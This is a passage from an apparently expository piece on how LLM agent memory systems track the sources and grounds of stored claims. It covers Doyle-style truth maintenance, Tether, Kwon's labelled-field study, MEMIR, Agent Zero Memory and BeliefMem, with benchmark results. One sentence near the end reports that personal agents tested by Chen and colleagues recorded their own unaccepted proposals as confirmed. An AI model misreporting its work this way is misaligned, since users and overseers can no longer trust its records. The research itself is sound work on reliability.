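Withdrawing a claim leaves open whether it is true. The job may, for example, have crashed just after copying the last record. If the agent compares the two databases and finds that they match, it can record the match as a second reason for T, which restores both T and S.

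Under Harman's rule, the agent should also give up S if it comes to believe that its reasons for S were bad, so it has to know what those reasons were. An agent that stored only S would still switch off the server after reading the error message.

Peter Gärdenfors, another critic of systems like Doyle's, argued that keeping track of sources takes far more work than it is worth, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much work it takes. If no reason includes an assumption, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of claims. For 100 claims, that is roughly a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. If some reasons include assumptions, the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. But Gärdenfors's own method ranks beliefs by how much a person should resist giving them up, and Doyle argued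 that keeping such a ranking up to date would take at least as much work if it held the same information.

Harman and Gärdenfors also pointed to experiments in which people forgot their reasons for beliefs and kept the beliefs after the evidence had been discredited. Doyle answered that a useful program doesn't have to reason as people do. That seems right for agents, since users would presumably want them to keep track of their reasons and drop beliefs that lose their support.

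A more serious limit is that Doyle's program doesn't represent what its claims mean, so something else has to supply the reasons for them. In an agent, a language model has to pick those reasons out of conversations and tool outputs.

### Recording what a verdict rests on

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (October 2026) describes Tether, a memory system that applies this idea to language model agents. The test is a simulated registry where an agent verifies and publishes objects such as software libraries. In one history, a library depends on a model signed with a security key, and the library, model and key all pass verification in the first session. In session 23, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory records that the library passed, which was true at the time.

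When Tether's writer, a language model, stores a verdict, it also records links to the exact versions of everything the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary software follows these links, which the agent never sees, through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version, the software changes "passed" to "not established".

The table shows results for 720 requests using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with reasoning off. The second column gives the share of objects that the agent published even though something they depended on had failed.

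| Memory | Published despite a failed dependency | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent with no memory. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. A much cruder method, which discards every stored verdict after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

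The agent with separate facts often couldn't have known about the problem, because its memory search hadn't returned anything about the failure. In those cases, it published 645 of the 657 affected objects that it decided on without a check. But it also published 199 of 318 when it could see a record of the failure.

In another version, the agent could read the records behind each verdict and judge for itself. With that access, it published 2.6% of the affected objects, compared with 0.3% without it, and its requests were 55% longer. This partly supports Harman, because the reasons were worth storing but the model did better when software used them and kept them out of its context.

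Tether's main weakness is that the writer can miss a link. In a harder set of histories, the user sometimes explained what depended on what in a different session from the verification.

| When the user explained the dependencies | Links recorded | Published despite a failed dependency |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
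| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published one affected object out of 370 when the chain of links was complete, but 40 out of 81 when a link was missing.

Weaker writers also missed links and failures in the original histories. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, the system still published 30% of the affected objects, compared with 78% for separate facts. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language, users sometimes mentioned an advisory only in passing, as a range of versions. The writer, gpt-6-luna again, often failed to mark the versions it had stored as affected. The agent then had no recorded failure to find by following links, and it published about two thirds of those objects.

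### Labels and compression

Many memory systems store only text, so the source has to survive in the wording. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (August 2026), Kwon tested whether it matters how a note presents its source. He wrote 60 claims, on subjects from office projects to medicine, in two forms with the same content. In terms of the database example, they look like this:

- **Labelled fields:** The old server is unused / SOURCE: the engineer / CERTAINTY: not confirmed
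- **Brackets:** The old server is unused (per the engineer; not confirmed)

A Claude model then compressed eight notes, one of which contained the claim, to a total of 25 or 12 words. The other seven notes were the same for both forms. A second model call, given only the compressed text, classified the claim as stated as fact, stated with some qualification, or left out. The table shows how often the qualification was kept.

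| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Difference, in points | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 | 1 |

(Kwon calculated the differences before rounding.)

The last column is a preregistered replication. Kwon published the new claims, a prediction and a rule for judging the result before running the replication. He had good reason to, because he had written 50 of the first 60 claims after an initial ten showed almost no effect.

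Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost the qualification about 70% of the time, often by dropping the whole claim. With a 25-word limit, it kept the qualification for 44% of labelled claims, stored 11% as plain fact and dropped 45%. For bracketed claims, the figures were 21%, 28% and 52%. A dropped claim is usually less dangerous than a rumour stored as fact, so the fall in claims stored as fact, from 28% to 11%, may be the most useful result. With looser word limits, the choice of form made little difference.

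### Which part of the format helps

The two forms differ in several ways, so Kwon wrote each claim in four more forms and compared the forms in pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each change added.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to details already on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the details out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Turning unbracketed details into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
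| Putting bracketed details on separate lines, without labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence after the brackets | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models, but extra length helped neither, even though the padded note was the longest of the six forms. Full sentences made the biggest difference to Haiku and almost none to Sonnet, so testing only one of these models would have led a developer to the wrong general conclusion. A note written entirely in sentences, such as "This came from the engineer. It is not confirmed", did about as well as labelled fields on both models, though the data can't show that the two are equally good. Stating the source plainly seems to matter more than using any particular layout.

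The evidence for labels is weaker than the table suggests, because a Claude model did all the judging. Kwon also scored the results with a word-matching program. Those scores confirmed the advantage of fields over brackets, but not the separate contribution of labels, probably because the program can't recognise "CERTAINTY: hedged" as a hedge. They also showed that the irrelevant sentence slightly helped Sonnet, so padding may not be harmful.

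Labelled fields did worst when sources disagreed, which is when an agent most needs to know the source. In one of Kwon's claims, the sales team says that the Helsinki office manages a client, while the account plan lists Berlin. A single SOURCE field has to hold both, which recreates the compressed asides that the fields were supposed to replace. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources, and across seven such claims, fields had almost no advantage on Sonnet. The obvious fix is to allow several sources per claim, but Kwon hasn't tested it.

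Kwon compares the fields to evidentials in languages that require them, because a required field is harder to leave out than an optional "reportedly". A program can also check the fields without understanding the sentence. Kwon's program rejects a record if the original text names a speaker but SOURCE is empty, or if the original contains a hedge but CERTAINTY is "asserted". It uses a word list to find hedges, so it misses any that aren't on the list.

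### Keeping evidence apart from conclusions

Other systems store several kinds of record and limit what the agent may do with each. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe one called MEMIR. It stores exact excerpts from conversations, search cues such as names and dates, and claims that a model writes from the excerpts. Every cue or claim x has to satisfy

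∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of excerpts and sup(x) is the set of excerpts that x points to. In words, each cue or claim must point to at least one excerpt. A search may match any kind of record, but the answering model receives only claims as facts, together with the excerpts behind them. In one example, an early conversation set a time of 3 PM and a later one changed it to 4 PM. The system retrieved both claims, answered 4 PM and treated the earlier one as history.

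The rule guarantees that an excerpt is attached, but not that it supports the claim. A model could write "the transfer is complete", cite a line about falling disk use, and satisfy the rule. A reader who opened the excerpt could see that the claim was an inference, but the record would have no label to show this.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, do add such a label. Each item in their commercial system carries

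π(x) = ⟨o, t, ev⟩

where t is the time of creation, ev is a pointer to the evidence, and the origin o is SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL. INFER covers conclusions, but there is no value for assumptions. The system also keeps facts read directly from sources apart from what it has inferred, which it may revise. It copies the user's own curated notes into a separate store by fixed rules. No model extracts facts at that step, so no model can add a guess.

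The system's "citation lock" lets an agent cite only items it has opened, and requires it to abstain unless those items support every statement in its answer. Zhu and Wu write that this makes fabrication structurally impossible. Software can enforce the first requirement, but the second needs judgment. An agent could open the engineer's message, cite it, and still write that the connection logs show the server is unused.

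### Do the benchmarks test source tracking?

Both systems did well on standard memory benchmarks. On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. Its score for resolving contradictions was 32.3, compared with 20.6. On LoCoMo, which also covers long conversations, it led in three of four categories but trailed on questions that combine several facts. Agent Zero Memory scored 93.6% on LoCoMo, compared with 92.5% for Mem0. On LongMemEval it scored 95.6%, compared with 94.9% for the next best system, a lead of about four questions out of 500.

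The lead over other systems is hard to interpret because Zhu and Wu took those systems' scores from reports that used different set-ups. Mem0, for example, scores 92.5% on LoCoMo in their comparison but 48% to 71%, depending on the category, in the comparison by Jin and colleagues.

More importantly, these benchmarks score only answers, so a system that answers "4 PM" gets full marks whether or not it has kept track of who changed the time. Some questions reward related skills, such as preferring an update to an older fact, or declining to answer when nobody gave the information. But none requires a system to identify whether a claim came from observation, from someone else or from inference. Zhu and Wu also didn't test their system without the origin labels or the citation lock, so the contribution of these features is unknown. They removed only one of the two search methods at a time, which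 lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

Wang and colleagues' survey of how to record what agents do points out that a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it. They catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the whole chain from a claim back to its origins. The registry test for Tether comes closer than LoCoMo because the right action depends on what a verdict is based on, so remembering the verdict alone isn't enough. An agent can still get a perfect safety score on the registry test by ignoring its memory and checking everything, so the result has to include the number of checks.

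### Storing more than one conclusion

An agent doesn't have to decide at once what an observation means. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If it stores "the service has failed", it will stop using the service and never find out that it had merely hit a temporary limit. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with a weight p. When a new observation supports an explanation with strength Δ, the new weight is

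p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Suppose the engineer's message gives the claim "the old server is unused" a weight of 0.8. If a wiki page then supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, the weight rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, even if the page's author only copied the engineer's message. The formula therefore counts copied evidence twice, as some models already do without it.

An observation that supports a rival explanation cuts the weight to 0.25, however much evidence came before, though the system archives the old value. A single misleading log line could therefore outweigh a long record. The weights for rival explanations don't have to add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues warn that they are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

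BeliefMem was tested in a simulated household, on tasks such as finding and moving objects. With Qwen3-Next-80B, agents using BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks with half of the available memories and 58.7% with all of them, compared with 54.0% for the best rival system. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

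Replacing the weighted explanations with single conclusions cut success to 28.7%, but the drop probably overstates the explanations' value, because the reduced version seems to have been a weak single-conclusion system. It scored 22.6 on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, while Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 in the researchers' own run.

Weights also can't replace source labels, since a log line and a confidently stated rumour could both have a weight of 0.8. BeliefMem stores references to its evidence, but its published tests don't measure whether agents use them.

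### What the methods cost and how they fail

| Method | What it adds to a claim | Reported cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | Source, certainty and date | About 12 more characters than brackets | Sources disagree, or a field has the wrong value |
| Tether | Links to what a verdict rests on | 11% of the store, and 21% more tokens to write it | The writer misses a link or a failure |
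| MEMIR | Links to exact excerpts | Extra processing when writing, not measured | The excerpt doesn't support the claim |
| Agent Zero Memory | Origin, time and evidence | 0.2 to 5 US cents per LongMemEval question for the whole system | A citation doesn't support the answer |
| BeliefMem | Rival conclusions with weights | Grows with the number of rivals and old versions | Copies count as new evidence |

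Storage is the smallest of these problems, since each of Tether's links takes up about 80 bytes. Following the links takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. Unnecessary caution is a bigger problem. Tether withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still valid, because something they rested on had a newer version. Checking again doesn't clear such a warning, so the agent has to repeat the check every time the same object comes up.

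A label that is wrong from the start is harder to deal with. Kwon points out that a rumour marked "asserted" is worse than a missing field, because a program that only looks for empty fields will accept it. Such a mistake is plausible, since the personal agents that Chen and colleagues tested recorded their own unaccepted proposals as confirmed. Software could fill in part of the label from the tool or account a text came through, but it would still need help labelling a log line that an engineer pastes into a message.

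A model may also have the right label and ignore it, as several did with "unverified" tags and with the track records of observers. Tether avoids this problem by changing the verdict itself, so the model doesn't have to work out what a label implies. This worked even with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which never published an object whose verdict the software had withdrawn. A developer could go further and have the software block the shutdown of the old server while the claim that it is safe to shut down is withdrawn.

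Training might make models better at using labels, or at reporting sources without them, but none of the five projects in the table trained a model to do either. OpenAI's rewards for admitting failure on impossible tasks suggest one way to start. To reward correct answers, developers would need to know the actual source of each claim. A log of tool calls and messages can show what an agent saw and what it was told, but it can't separate inferences from assumptions. This is also an obstacle to training probes. A reward based on the agent's own explanation would teach it only to explain itself convincingly.
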